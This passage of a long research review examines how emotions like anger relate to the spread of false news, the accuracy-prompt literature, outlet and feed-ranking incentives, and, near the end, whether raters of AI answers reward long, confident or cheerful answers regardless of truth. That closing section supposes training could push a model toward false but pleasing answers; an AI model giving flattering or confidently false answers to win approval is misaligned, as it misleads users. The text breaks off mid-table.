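For every emotion in the table with a significant relation to cascade size, the direction is the opposite of what the emotion's frequency might suggest. Replies to false rumours contained more surprise, disgust and fear, but the false rumours with the most of these emotions had smaller cascades. Both can be true because one column compares false rumours with true ones, and the other compares false rumours with each other.

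In the invented example below, there are 100 false and 100 true rumours.

| | False rumours | True rumours |
|---|---|---|
| Surprised replies | 60 rumours, averaging 20 users | 30 rumours, averaging 10 users |
| No surprised replies | 40 rumours, averaging 45 users | 70 rumours, averaging 10 users |
| All rumours | 30 users | 10 users |

False rumours spread three times as far as true ones, and surprise is twice as common among them. But surprise doesn't explain their lead. The false rumours with surprise spread less far than those without it, so they lower the average.

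The contribution of an emotion to the lead of false news has two parts. Let p be the share of rumours that have the emotion, and e the number of extra users that go with it, with F for false rumours and T for true ones:

contribution = (p_F − p_T) × e_T + p_F × (e_F − e_T)

The frequency part, before the plus sign, is positive if the emotion is more common in false rumours and goes with wider spread in general. The effect part, after the plus sign, is positive if the emotion adds more to the spread of false rumours than to that of true ones. In the example, e_T is 0 and e_F is −25, so the contribution is 0.3 × 0 + 0.6 × (−25) = −15 users. Without this contribution, false rumours would lead by 35 users instead of 20.

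Pröllochs and colleagues estimated the effect part with a regression that allowed each emotion a different effect for false and for true rumours. They controlled for the account that posted the rumour, and gave each rumour its own baseline. For sentiment (the share of positive words minus the share of negative ones) the model has this form:

ln(expected size) = a + b₁ × F + b₂ × s + b₃ × (F × s) + terms for the account and the rumour

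Here F is 1 for a false rumour and 0 for a true one, and s is the sentiment of the replies in standard deviations. One more standard deviation of positive sentiment changes the logarithm of the size by b₂ for a true rumour and by b₂ + b₃ for a false one.

Pröllochs and colleagues report in their abstract that false rumours with one standard deviation more positive sentiment reach 61.44% more users. That figure comes from b₃ alone (e^0.479 = 1.6144), which measures how much the effect for false rumours differs from the effect for true ones. Since b₂, the effect for true rumours, was negative, the gain for false rumours must be below 61%. The paper also reports that the effects were larger for false rumours than for true ones, so b₂ cannot be below −0.24 and the gain must be between 27% and 61%. The corresponding differences were 38% for the lifetime of a cascade and 5% for its structural virality.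 Negative language was more common in replies to false rumours, so sentiment shows the same reversal as the separate emotions.

The eight emotion shares add up to 1, so a regression cannot estimate all eight effects separately. Pröllochs and colleagues therefore used the difference between each emotion and its opposite on Plutchik's wheel: anticipation minus surprise, anger minus fear, trust minus disgust, and joy minus sadness. "Anger goes with larger false cascades" and "fear goes with smaller ones" are therefore one result, and the regression does not show whether larger cascades go with more anger, less fear or both. They also tried all eight emotions as separate variables, and the findings for anticipation, trust and anger held, but that version still has the problem that the shares add up to 1.

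A likely reason for the reversal is that replies reflect whether people believe the rumour. Those who believe it may express trust and pass it on, while those who doubt it may express surprise or disgust and not share it. The replies would then show how many readers believed the story rather than which feelings drive sharing.

Pröllochs and colleagues don't claim causation, though they mention an argument that such estimates should be close to causal because a tweet comes before its cascade. That argument applies to the words in a tweet, but these scores come from the replies. It is also unclear how many cascades the result is based on. Pröllochs and colleagues report dropping only 149 cascades for containing no emotional words, which is hard to reconcile with the 2018 supplement, where most cascades had no replies.

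### Anger and hostility in the posts

Scoring the post itself avoids the problem of timing, because its words are fixed before anybody reshares it. In *Anger makes fake news viral online*, Chuai and Zhao (2020) scored 22,479 false and 10,000 true items posted between 2011 and 2016 on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They used a Chinese lexicon that covered anger, disgust, joy, sadness and fear, but not surprise.

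Large accounts get more reshares whatever they post, so Chuai and Zhao studied false posts that had spread widely from accounts with few followers. They compared these with true and false posts that had spread little from accounts with many followers. The widely shared false posts contained more anger and less joy. The same differences appeared, but were smaller, when they compared all the false posts with all the true ones. Levels of disgust were almost the same in every group, and fear was most prominent in the false posts that had spread little despite a large audience.

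They then estimated how a false post's retweets changed with its mix of emotions. Raising the share of anger by 0.1 and lowering joy by the same amount went with 5.8 more retweets. Raising anger by 0.1 at the expense of the other negative emotions, with joy unchanged, went with only 2.2 more. The remaining 3.6 go with the loss of joy, so in this model the lack of joy mattered more than anger, the emotion named in the paper's title.

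Chuai and Zhao describe the relation as causal, based on a regression that controls for followers, topic, length, links, date and whether the post concerned an emergency, among other things. Those controls rule out several alternatives, but angry and calm posts may also differ in how contentious their claims are or how politically engaged their readers are. The sampling also accounts for some of the gap in retweets between false and true posts, because a Weibo committee had confirmed the false ones after they had spread widely, while the true ones came from accounts that Weibo had verified. This is less of a problem for the figures of 5.8 and 2.2, which compare false posts with each other.

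Chuai and Zhao also put 15 of the news items in a questionnaire that asked active Weibo users why they would repost them, and received 1,291 valid responses. Respondents reported stronger motives to share information and manage their anxiety for items dominated by anger, and a stronger motive to present themselves well for items dominated by joy. Their reported motives may not be their real ones.

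In *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2022) scored the original tweets of 10,610 rumour cascades about the pandemic, which had 24.3 million retweets. Three fact-checking organisations had rated 4,979 of the cascades false and 3,748 true, and the rest were mixed. The accounts were much more prominent than those in the 2018 data, with 2.3 million followers on average, and Twitter had verified 55% of them.

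They used two families of emotions rather than single ones. "Other-condemning" emotions (anger, disgust and contempt) are about what other people do, and "self-conscious" emotions (shame, pride and guilt) are about oneself. To check the scores, two trained assistants rated how closely each of 400 tweets related to each family. On average the ratings agreed with the lexicon, which shows that the lexicon can separate large groups of tweets but not that it is right about any particular one.

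False rumours got about 16% more retweets than true ones in a model that left out emotion. When the model included emotion, this advantage depended on it. For false rumours, a one-standard-deviation increase in other-condemning emotion was associated with 27% more retweets, and the same increase in self-conscious emotion with 23% fewer. (The paper gives the second ratio as 1.23, which would be an increase, so it presumably should be 0.77.) Neither kind of emotion had a significant effect for true rumours. The average tweet scored 0.17 for other-condemning emotion, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the 27% corresponds to a large change in wording, from slightly to openly hostile.

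The increase was larger for political rumours (61%) than for health rumours (34%). It was not significant for the remaining rumours, which were far fewer. Solovev and Pröllochs could not score another 3,663 tweets that Twitter or their authors had deleted, about two thirds of which were probably false. If those tweets were angrier than the rest or had spread differently, the estimates could change. The 2018 study avoided this problem by including deleted tweets.

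These results seem to contradict the finding that false rumours spread further when the replies are positive, but they could both be true because a hostile post can get friendly replies. Someone who accuses a politician of a crime will get replies like "Thank you for saying this" from people who already dislike the politician, who are also the most likely to pass the accusation on. Nobody has tested this explanation by scoring the posts and replies of the same rumours together.

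### Outrage on Facebook and Twitter

The largest study of the subject is *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). The paper reports eight studies on American data, covering 1,063,298 Facebook links and 44,529 tweets by 24,007 users, and two experiments with 1,475 participants. Outrage here means a mixture of anger and disgust at something that seems morally wrong.

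McLoughlin and colleagues report in *Science* that misinformation sources evoked more outrage than trustworthy ones, and that outrage helped misinformation spread at least as much as it helped trustworthy news. Even if outrage helps both kinds of news equally, false news gains more from it because unreliable sites evoke it more often. For COVID-19 rumours, Solovev and Pröllochs found instead that hostility was associated with more retweets only when the rumour was false. McLoughlin and colleagues compared sources, however, and an outrageous story from an unreliable site can still be true.

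McLoughlin and colleagues also found that people were more willing to share outrage-evoking misinformation without reading it first. Brady told Kellogg Insight, in *Feeling outraged?*, that such misinformation tends to put people in a state where they pay little attention to accuracy. McLoughlin and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to counter with measures that assume people want to share accurate information. Prompts to consider accuracy, which Juul and Ugander favour, rely on that assumption.

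Angry reactions are ambiguous in the same way as surprised replies. Some readers who respond angrily to a false article are angry about what it describes, and others are angry that somebody published it. According to a summary of the study by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), a ranking algorithm may promote the article even if a reader meant to condemn it as misinformation.

Asking readers about their feelings avoids some of the problems with word lists and reaction buttons. *Emotions in misinformation studies* reports an experiment in which participants rated their emotional responses to false and real news items. They were angrier at the false items, by 0.67 points on a 6-point scale, and less happy or excited. They also felt slightly more sadness and fear, but neither difference was significant. This supports the idea that false news provokes anger, but it doesn't show that the angrier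 readers would have shared more.

Anger may also be a trait of the people who see a lot of false news. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* scored more than 4,000 users by how much misinformation came from the politicians and other prominent people they followed. Users with higher scores expressed more moral outrage in their own tweets (a standardised coefficient of 0.11, or 0.33 after controlling for ideology) and used more toxic language. These correlations don't establish whether the exposure made people angrier or angry people chose to follow such accounts. If angry people both post and receive more false claims, anger and false news will be correlated even if nobody shares a claim because it expresses anger.

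Fairly consistent evidence shows that false health claims use more emotion than factual ones. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, cites a review in which misinformation contained more emotional arguments and rhetoric than factual information did in 14 of 15 studies. This finding doesn't establish whether the more emotional false claims spread further.

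### The dispute over moral contagion

Much of this work builds on a claim about all tweets, true or false. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) counted words that are both moral and emotional in about 560,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional such word went with about 20% more retweets, mostly from people with similar politics. At that rate, a tweet with two such words would get 44% more retweets than one with none (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). They called this pattern moral contagion.

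Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, tested how well the moral contagion model predicts retweets in data it was not fitted to. It did no better than a deliberately absurd model that predicts retweets from the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. Longer tweets usually contain more of these letters and more moral and emotional words, and length may itself affect retweets. In a sample this large, statistical significance alone is weak evidence that moral language spreads tweets.

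Brady and Van Bavel answered with a preregistered replication and a meta-analysis of data from several laboratories. The average effect was still positive, at about 13% per word. The original result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of three topics, but the objection remains, because replicating a correlation in more datasets doesn't remove its confounders.

The objection applies less directly to the COVID-19 study because Solovev and Pröllochs used shares of emotional words, which do not automatically rise with length as counts do. It applies in part to the Weibo study, where Chuai and Zhao used shares and also controlled for length. Neither study compared its predictions on new data with those of a meaningless model.

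### Which effects recur

| Emotion | Commoner in false news? | Goes with wider spread of false news? |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Yes in Weibo posts, in reactions to unreliable sources and in readers' own reports; no in Twitter replies | Yes in Weibo posts, COVID-19 tweets (with disgust and contempt), outrage on Facebook and Twitter, and Twitter replies (against fear) |
| Joy | No in Weibo posts, Twitter replies and readers' own reports | No on Weibo, where it goes with fewer retweets; no significant relation in Twitter replies |
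| Disgust | Yes in Twitter replies; about equal in Weibo posts | No in Twitter replies (against trust); the COVID-19 and outrage studies combine it with anger |
| Fear | Yes in Twitter replies; no significant difference in readers' own reports | No in Twitter replies (against anger); on Weibo, most prominent in false posts that failed to spread |
| Surprise | Yes in Twitter replies | No in Twitter replies (against anticipation) |

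Anger is the only emotion associated with wider spread of false news in every dataset that measured it, across two languages, several platforms and both posts and replies. The size of the effect is much less certain because the studies measure it differently. The Weibo study reports it per tenth of a post's emotional content and the COVID-19 study per standard deviation, while the COVID-19 and outrage studies combine anger with disgust.

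False news is also less joyful than true news wherever researchers have compared the two, but only the Weibo data show that joy goes with fewer reshares. Only in the replies to the 2018 rumours did true stories draw more trust and anticipation than false ones, and this difference probably reflects whether people believed the story.

The 2018 paper emphasised its result for surprise, which rests on a single set of replies. None of the later studies of posts measured surprise, so surprising posts may still spread better even if the replies don't show it. An experiment could settle this by giving people the same claim in surprising, angry and neutral wordings and counting actual reshares of each. McLoughlin and colleagues' experiments come closest, but they concern outrage and compare people's willingness to share, not how far real posts travel.

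## Does engagement with false news show that people want it?

False stories that provoke anger tend to get more reshares. The simplest explanation is that people like them. Another possibility is that readers prefer true stories but don't think about truth when they decide what to share. Outlets and ranking programs may also create the pattern by showing more false stories to the most responsive readers, whatever those readers prefer.

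These explanations lead to different predictions. If people want false stories, reminding them about accuracy should have little effect on what they share. If they aren't paying attention to accuracy, a reminder should stop them sharing stories they can recognise as false. If outlets or ranking algorithms create the pattern, readers could tell researchers they prefer true stories and still engage more with false ones.

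Experiments give little support to the idea that people generally want false news. They suggest that inattention explains at least a small part of the sharing of false headlines. Outlets and ranking algorithms could also create false news's engagement advantage, but it is unclear how much of it comes from them.

### Judging a headline and sharing it

In March 2020, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues showed 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19 to 853 Americans who used Facebook or Twitter (*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, 2020). They asked some participants whether each claim was accurate and the others whether they would consider sharing the story online.

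Participants who judged accuracy were much better at separating true headlines from false ones than those who decided what to share. The truth of a headline shifted accuracy judgements by 0.66 standard deviations, but sharing decisions by only 0.12. About a third more people were willing to share the false headlines than rated them accurate. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) likewise report in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (*Nature*) that the truth of a headline had a large effect on accuracy judgements and little effect on what people intended to share.

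Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, explain this gap by inattention. People scroll quickly through news mixed with family photos and cat videos, and the counts of likes and shares draw their attention to what others think. Pennycook and Rand describe this with a model in which a person considers only some of her preferences at any moment. Her expected benefit from sharing a post is:

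U = −a₁ × β₁ × (how false the post is) + a₂ × β₂ × (its second quality) + … + aₖ × βₖ × (its last quality)

The other qualities might be humour or agreement with her politics. Each β measures how much she cares about a quality, and each a is 1 if she is considering that quality and 0 if she isn't. She can consider only a limited number of qualities at once. The higher U is, the more likely she is to share.

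Suppose a false post is funny and flatters her party. She cares 3 units about not spreading falsehoods, 2 about her party and 2 about humour, and she can consider two qualities at a time. If she considers party and humour, U is 2 + 2 = 4 and she will probably share the post. If she considers accuracy and humour, U is −3 + 2 = −1 and she probably won't. She cares most about accuracy in both cases. But if she shares the post, the platform records the same share as it would from somebody who doesn't mind spreading falsehoods.

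The gap between what people judge to be accurate and what they share does not prove that they share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy. People may share a claim they doubt in order to ask their friends about it, and a few enjoy causing trouble. Pennycook and Rand argue that prompts can distinguish inattention from these motives, because a reminder about accuracy should not affect people who already know that a story is false and share it anyway.

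### What accuracy prompts change

An accuracy prompt is a short reminder that gets people thinking about whether news is true. In the most common version, participants judge the accuracy of one neutral headline before the main task. When Pennycook and colleagues tried this with COVID-19 headlines in 2020, it nearly tripled discernment, the difference between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones.

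Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, later combined all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They included unpublished experiments and analysed them all in the same way, so selective publication cannot explain the result. The table gives average willingness to share on a scale from 0 to 1.

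| | Without a prompt | After a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| Discernment | 0.055 | 0.095 |

Pennycook and Rand report a 72% increase in discernment. The percentage is large because discernment was so low to begin with. After a prompt, willingness to share false headlines fell by about 10% but was still about three quarters as high as willingness to share true ones.

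Several details support the idea that prompts work through attention. The prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least plausible. Asking people how funny or entertaining headlines were had no such effect. Prompted participants also rated accuracy no more important than other participants did, which suggests that the prompt did not change their preferences.

Participants in a survey may guess what the researchers hope to see. An experiment on Twitter avoided this problem because its subjects didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers set up automated accounts with names like "CookingBot" and followed users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars. On a randomly chosen date, they sent each user who followed back a private message asking them to judge the accuracy of a neutral headline. Few people replied, but in the 24 hours after the message, users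 shared links to more trustworthy sites. The researchers measured the quality of the sites, so the result doesn't show how many false stories the message stopped.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the COVID-19 experiment and found no effect among the first 701 participants (p = 0.67), but a small one after recruiting 882 more. Whether a headline was true changed prompted participants' willingness to share it by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the rest. The p-value for the combined sample was 0.017, but this was not corrected for testing the same idea twice, which raises the chance of a false positive.

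Researchers also disagree about whether accuracy prompts work on conservatives. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites research in which the prompts had no effect on American conservatives or Spanish far-right voters. Pennycook and Rand found a weaker effect among Republicans in samples from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, but did not reliably find this difference in more representative samples. To settle the matter, researchers from both sides jointly analyzed 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel, Rathje and colleagues report that prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis. However, the effect of the single-headline prompt depended significantly on partisanship.

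The effects look even smaller on a real platform. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* reports a trial with 33 million Facebook users, who saw ads reminding them to think about accuracy. Users who had shared misinformation before were 2.6% less likely to share it in the hour after seeing an ad. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* calls the effects in this field "typically small to very small", and the result in its title suggests that prompts help least where false news is most common.

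Inattention could be a major cause even if prompts have a small effect. Many people will ignore an advertisement, and somebody who thinks about accuracy for one post may have forgotten it by the next. Prompts also cannot help when a reader sincerely believes a false story. The experiments therefore suggest only a minimum for the share of the problem that comes from inattention.

### How an outlet can make falsehood look popular

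Readers can engage only with what somebody has published, so engagement data reflect publishers' choices as well as readers'. Stewart, Arechar and colleagues (2024), in *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, use a mathematical model to show that an outlet can get more engagement for its false stories than for its true ones even if its readers prefer the truth.

In the model, an outlet publishes a series of stories, and a reader either engages with each one or ignores it. The outlet chooses whether the next story will be true partly according to how the reader treated the last one. If e is 1 when the reader engaged with the last story and 0 when she ignored it, then:

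chance that the next story is true, after a true story = α + γ × e

chance that the next story is true, after a false story = β + θ × e

Here α and β are the outlet's baseline rates of publishing true stories, and γ and θ are its response to engagement. If γ and θ are negative, engagement makes the next story more likely to be false. (For a group of readers, e is the share of them who engaged.)

Let f be the long-run share of the outlet's stories that are false. Let T be the share of all its stories that are true and get engagement, and F the share that are false and get engagement. In the long run, the share of stories that are true must equal the average chance that the next one is true:

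1 − f = α(1 − f) + γT + βf + θF

Solving this for f gives:

f = (1 − α − γT − θF) ÷ (1 − α + β)

The reader's preferences affect how much she engages, but they do not appear in the equation. The outlet's four numbers determine the relation between her engagement and the share of false stories she gets. If she engages more, hoping to get more true stories, she can end up with more false ones.

Take an outlet with α = β = 0.8 and γ = θ = −0.8. If the reader ignored the last story, the next is true with a probability of 80%. If she engaged with it, the next is certain to be false. The equation becomes:

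f = 0.2 + 0.8 × (T + F)

An audience that never engages gets 20% false stories, and one that engages with three quarters of all stories gets 80%. The outlet uses true stories to win back readers who have drifted away, and false ones once it has their attention.

An invented example shows how this can make falsehood look popular. A reader ignores an outlet in busy weeks and reads it in quiet ones. In her quiet weeks she engages with 95% of the true stories and 70% of the false ones, or 75% of all stories.

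| | True stories | Engagements with them | False stories | Engagements with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet weeks | 20 | 19 | 80 | 56 |
| Busy weeks | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All weeks | 100 | 19 | 100 | 56 |

In this example, false stories get about three times as much engagement as true ones, even though the reader prefers true stories whenever she is reading, because most of the true stories come out when she isn't looking. The totals would be the same if the two rows represented different readers and the outlet could send each of them different stories. Stewart and colleagues found that the engagement gap between false and true stories shrinks when outlets are less able to target individual readers.

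To see which strategies succeed, they simulated 100 million randomly chosen outlets that responded to engagement, with readers who kept adjusting their habits to get more true stories. They counted a misinformation outlet as successful if more than half its stories were false and its engagement per false story was in the top tenth. All the successful outlets published more falsehood as engagement rose. For 72% of them, the share of false stories was always at least as large as the share of stories that got engagement, as it was for the outlet in the example.

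The effect depends on readers not keeping close track of what they get from an outlet. In the model, highly attentive readers who prefer the truth engage more with true stories, even at an outlet trying to spread false ones. Moderately inattentive readers with the same preference engage more with false stories.

Stewart and colleagues also modelled outlets that care only about engagement, and found that this can happen even when an outlet has no wish to spread falsehood. If such an outlet assumes that readers like false stories, it publishes more of them whenever engagement rises. The false stories then get more engagement than the true ones, which seems to confirm the assumption. Outlets that started with no assumption about what readers like ended up with more engagement for true stories. The outlet in the model could also represent any system that adjusts its output to feedback, such as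 a language model in training.

### Testing the model on real outlets

Stewart and colleagues compared the 25 most recent stories available from each of 20 misinformation sites and 20 mainstream ones, 1,000 in all. They looked up each story's Facebook engagement and recruited 1,000 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 headlines each, which gave 20 ratings per headline.

Engagement fell as perceived accuracy rose at the misinformation sites (average correlation −0.11), but increased with perceived accuracy at the mainstream sites (+0.13). Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but each accounts for less than 2% of the variation in engagement. Many headlines from misinformation sites also seemed more accurate than many from mainstream sites, as the model predicts for outlets that need believable stories to keep their readers.

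The negative correlation would have a simpler explanation if readers of misinformation sites preferred falsehood. Stewart and colleagues therefore surveyed 511 members of the public, 124 of whom said they regularly used at least one fake news site, and 119 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. All 630 rated the accuracy of a set of headlines and said how likely they were to click on and share each one.

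All the groups preferred headlines they thought accurate. For sharing, the standardised coefficient was 0.68 among members of the public who used misinformation sites, 0.59 among those who didn't, and 0.64 among the Twitter users. For clicking, the figures for the same groups were 0.66, 0.59 and 0.49. Stewart and colleagues conclude that misinformation sites' strategies, rather than their readers' tastes, produce the higher engagement with implausible stories.

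The survey is good evidence that people don't generally prefer false news, but it probably overstates how much accuracy matters to them on a real feed. Asking people to rate a headline's accuracy just before they say whether they would share it prompts them to think about accuracy. Stewart and colleagues repeated the survey without the ratings and got a similar pattern. However, when Pennycook and colleagues asked only about sharing, whether a headline was true made little difference to the answers. People also like to appear careful, and their survey answers have no consequences for them.

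The Facebook data have another possible explanation. A general sample of paid workers, not the readers of each site, rated the 1,000 headlines. A headline about a politician's secret crimes may seem implausible to most of these workers but quite believable to the site's regular audience. Those readers could then be choosing the stories they thought most accurate, and engagement would still correlate negatively with the workers' accuracy ratings. Neither the outlets' strategies nor a taste for falsehood would be needed to explain that correlation. Stewart and colleagues found data that fit the model, but they did not observe outlets changing what they published in response to engagement, which is the model's central assumption.

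Stewart and colleagues suggest that the model may also explain the 2018 Twitter result, because claims that Snopes has checked come largely from misinformation sources. The model may fit the sites that invented some of the claims, but it is a poor description of the people who posted them, since nearly all of those people started only one cascade and so had no series of stories to adjust.

A contrary suggestion from 2025 is that users' own preferences cause the advantage of low-quality news. Its main support is a comparison of seven platforms by Mosleh, Allen and Rand, in which low-quality links got more engagement even on Mastodon, which has no ranking algorithm. But outlets write the headlines that appear there and can adapt them to what has worked on other platforms.

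Users who post links are also producers in the model's sense. A user might post more links to unreliable sites when her followers are responsive, and go back to reliable ones when they lose interest. Comparing posts by the same user would not remove this effect, because false stories had a threefold lead in the example above even though it had only one outlet and one reader.

The two sets of findings are also compatible. Readers may react more to lively headlines, which unreliable sites probably write more often, and still prefer a story they believe to one they don't. Their engagement would then reflect a preference for lively headlines, not for falsehood. The 2025 comparison covers actual likes and reshares, so it is better evidence of what people do, but the surveys are better evidence of what people would choose if they stopped to think.

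### What an engagement-ranked feed shows people

Most large platforms use past engagement to decide what to show. In April 2023, Twitter's program predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, such as retweeting it, replying to it or spending at least two minutes on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users said they wanted the tweets that Twitter's program chose, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

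The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and had them install a browser extension. It hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

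| Tweets that the program chose, compared with the most recent ones | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to a political group the reader doesn't belong to | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", all tweets | +0.06 |
| "I want to see tweets like this", political tweets | −0.18 |

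Users slightly preferred the program's choices overall, so its predictions of engagement partly reflected what they wanted. For political tweets, however, they preferred the most recent ones. The engagement-based feed led people to spend more time on the platform, according to Twitter's own experiments, even though they liked its political content less.

Both sets of tweets depend on whom a user chose to follow, which makes the comparison stronger than earlier studies that only found a correlation between emotion and engagement. But it covers only one moment. Accounts may have learned to write angrier tweets because the program rewards them, and those tweets would appear in both sets. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. Milli and colleagues did not check whether any tweet was true, so their result is relevant to false news mainly because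 anger was associated with wider spread of false stories in every dataset where it was measured.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. For each user, they picked the ten tweets the user rated highest out of about twenty in the survey. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based feed.

Almost all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents was about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, it fell sharply without showing users more from their own side, an improvement they had not asked for. Asking people what they want thus removes much that annoys them but leaves the hostile content they enjoy. The pool of tweets was also very small, and a program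 had chosen about half of it for engagement, so a real feed of this kind might look quite different.

### When more use means less satisfaction

People might use a feed more and like it less because they do not fully control how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it. Some guests will be pleased and others were hoping the host would take the bowl away, but the host can't tell from the empty bowl which guests wanted more.

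In their model, a user looks at one item after another. She makes some decisions on reflection and others on impulse. After each item there is a probability q that she still gets something out of being there. There is also a probability p that an item pulls her impulsively on to the next, whether or not she wants to continue. Each item is worth v to her on average while she is still interested and nothing afterwards, and her time is worth W per item elsewhere. The expected results, if she visits at all, are:

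session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first term of each formula covers the items she wanted to see and the second covers those she saw because she couldn't stop. She knows roughly what a visit is worth to her and stays away if the net benefit is negative. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
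|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 items | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 items | 1.5 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.3 items | 0.2 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 (−0.5 if she came) |

The second and third feeds both lengthen the session from five items to six. One makes her better off and the other worse off, but a platform that records only session length cannot tell them apart. If the platform keeps making the feed harder to put down, engagement rises until she suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to please its users, so the problem comes from treating behaviour as a direct sign of what people want, not from greed.

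They don't conclude that compelling content is bad. In another version of the model, items that are harder to put down are also more enjoyable, and making them more compelling benefits the user up to a point. The model also counts only the reflective judgement as what the user really wants, which is a choice about values. Somebody who spends an evening on celebrity rumours and later calls it a waste of time may have enjoyed it more than she admits.

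The model doesn't account for whether a story is true. It applies to false news if a startling false headline keeps people scrolling but is worth little to them later. That seems likely for readers who care about accuracy and learn that the story was false, but readers who never find out may be satisfied. A platform could therefore give people exactly what they say they want and still mislead them.

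In *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, a review of research on the economics of news, Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026) conclude that short-run engagement may be only weakly, or even negatively, related to satisfaction. When engagement does rise with satisfaction, they expect better data on engagement to help readers find what suits them. In one of their examples, a survey in 48 countries and regions, 77% of people had watched news videos online in the past week, but most said they would rather read news than watch it. They take this as a sign that much of the growth in video comes from what publishers supply and platforms promote, although viewing figures alone would suggest that people wanted the change.

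### What happened when platforms used other signals

Platforms have for years used other signals alongside engagement to rank content, and some of the results are public. In the interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer discuss what they learned from a workshop with staff from several platforms. Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says low-quality content usually gets more engagement than better content.

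In 2019, Facebook ran an experiment that removed scores predicting, for example, whether a post was clickbait or came from an authoritative source. Stray said that people whose feeds lacked these scores used Facebook less. Iyer, who had worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, said that quality scores reduce engagement in the short term and that their benefit took about two years to appear. A company that judges changes to its feed by a few weeks of data would therefore reject a change that its users come to prefer. This account comes from leaked documents and people who favour quality scores, and neither Stray nor Iyer gave the size of the effect.

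Several platforms also ask users about single posts, for example whether they want to see more like this one. They train a program to predict the answers, as they do for clicks, and use the predictions in ranking. Survey answers are scarce compared with clicks, and only 1% or 2% of users touch the settings that control their feeds. The small X that removes a post gets more use, and Stray said that how people use it agrees well with what they say in surveys. It is still an imperfect guide to truth, since a reader can remove an accurate post because she dislikes what it reports.

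Facebook's treatment of news shows how much engagement depends on what a feed displays. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from 2016 to early 2025. Facebook gave news and political posts lower priority from 2021, and by 2024 reactions to news posts had fallen by about 78%. The organisations posted at least as much as before, and where the researchers had data, visits to their websites stayed fairly stable. Over the same period, reactions to the pages of 21 non-news organisations, such as shops and sports leagues, rose. Someone using reactions to measure demand would have concluded that Americans had lost most of their interest in news.

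Low-quality outlets lost more than others during those years. When Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially to low-quality news, so people were still willing to react to these outlets. Low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post over the whole period, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets, though those averages depend heavily on a few large outlets with devoted followers. Reactions may have recovered because readers like these outlets, or because the feed again showed their posts to people who react without thinking much about accuracy. Reaction counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. A test would need to ask the same readers what they thought of the posts they had reacted to.

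## Would raters of an AI's answers reward the same things as people who share news?

Raters would probably reward only some of the same things. False rumours on Twitter stood out for their unusual subjects, but an unusual subject can hardly help one answer beat another when both answer the same question. People who share news favour claims that fit their own beliefs, and raters probably do too. People voting on AI answers also favour long, cheerful and confident ones, and a false answer can be any of these. Training can then turn a small preference among raters into a large change in a model's answers.

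### How rating differs from sharing

Approval signals include thumbs-up buttons, paid comparisons and votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website later called LMArena. Visitors type a request, read the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

| | Resharing a post | Thumbs-up | Chatbot Arena vote | Paid comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | Whoever posted it | The user | The voter | The rater or the developer |
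| Who sees the choice | The sharer's followers | The company | The website | The developer |
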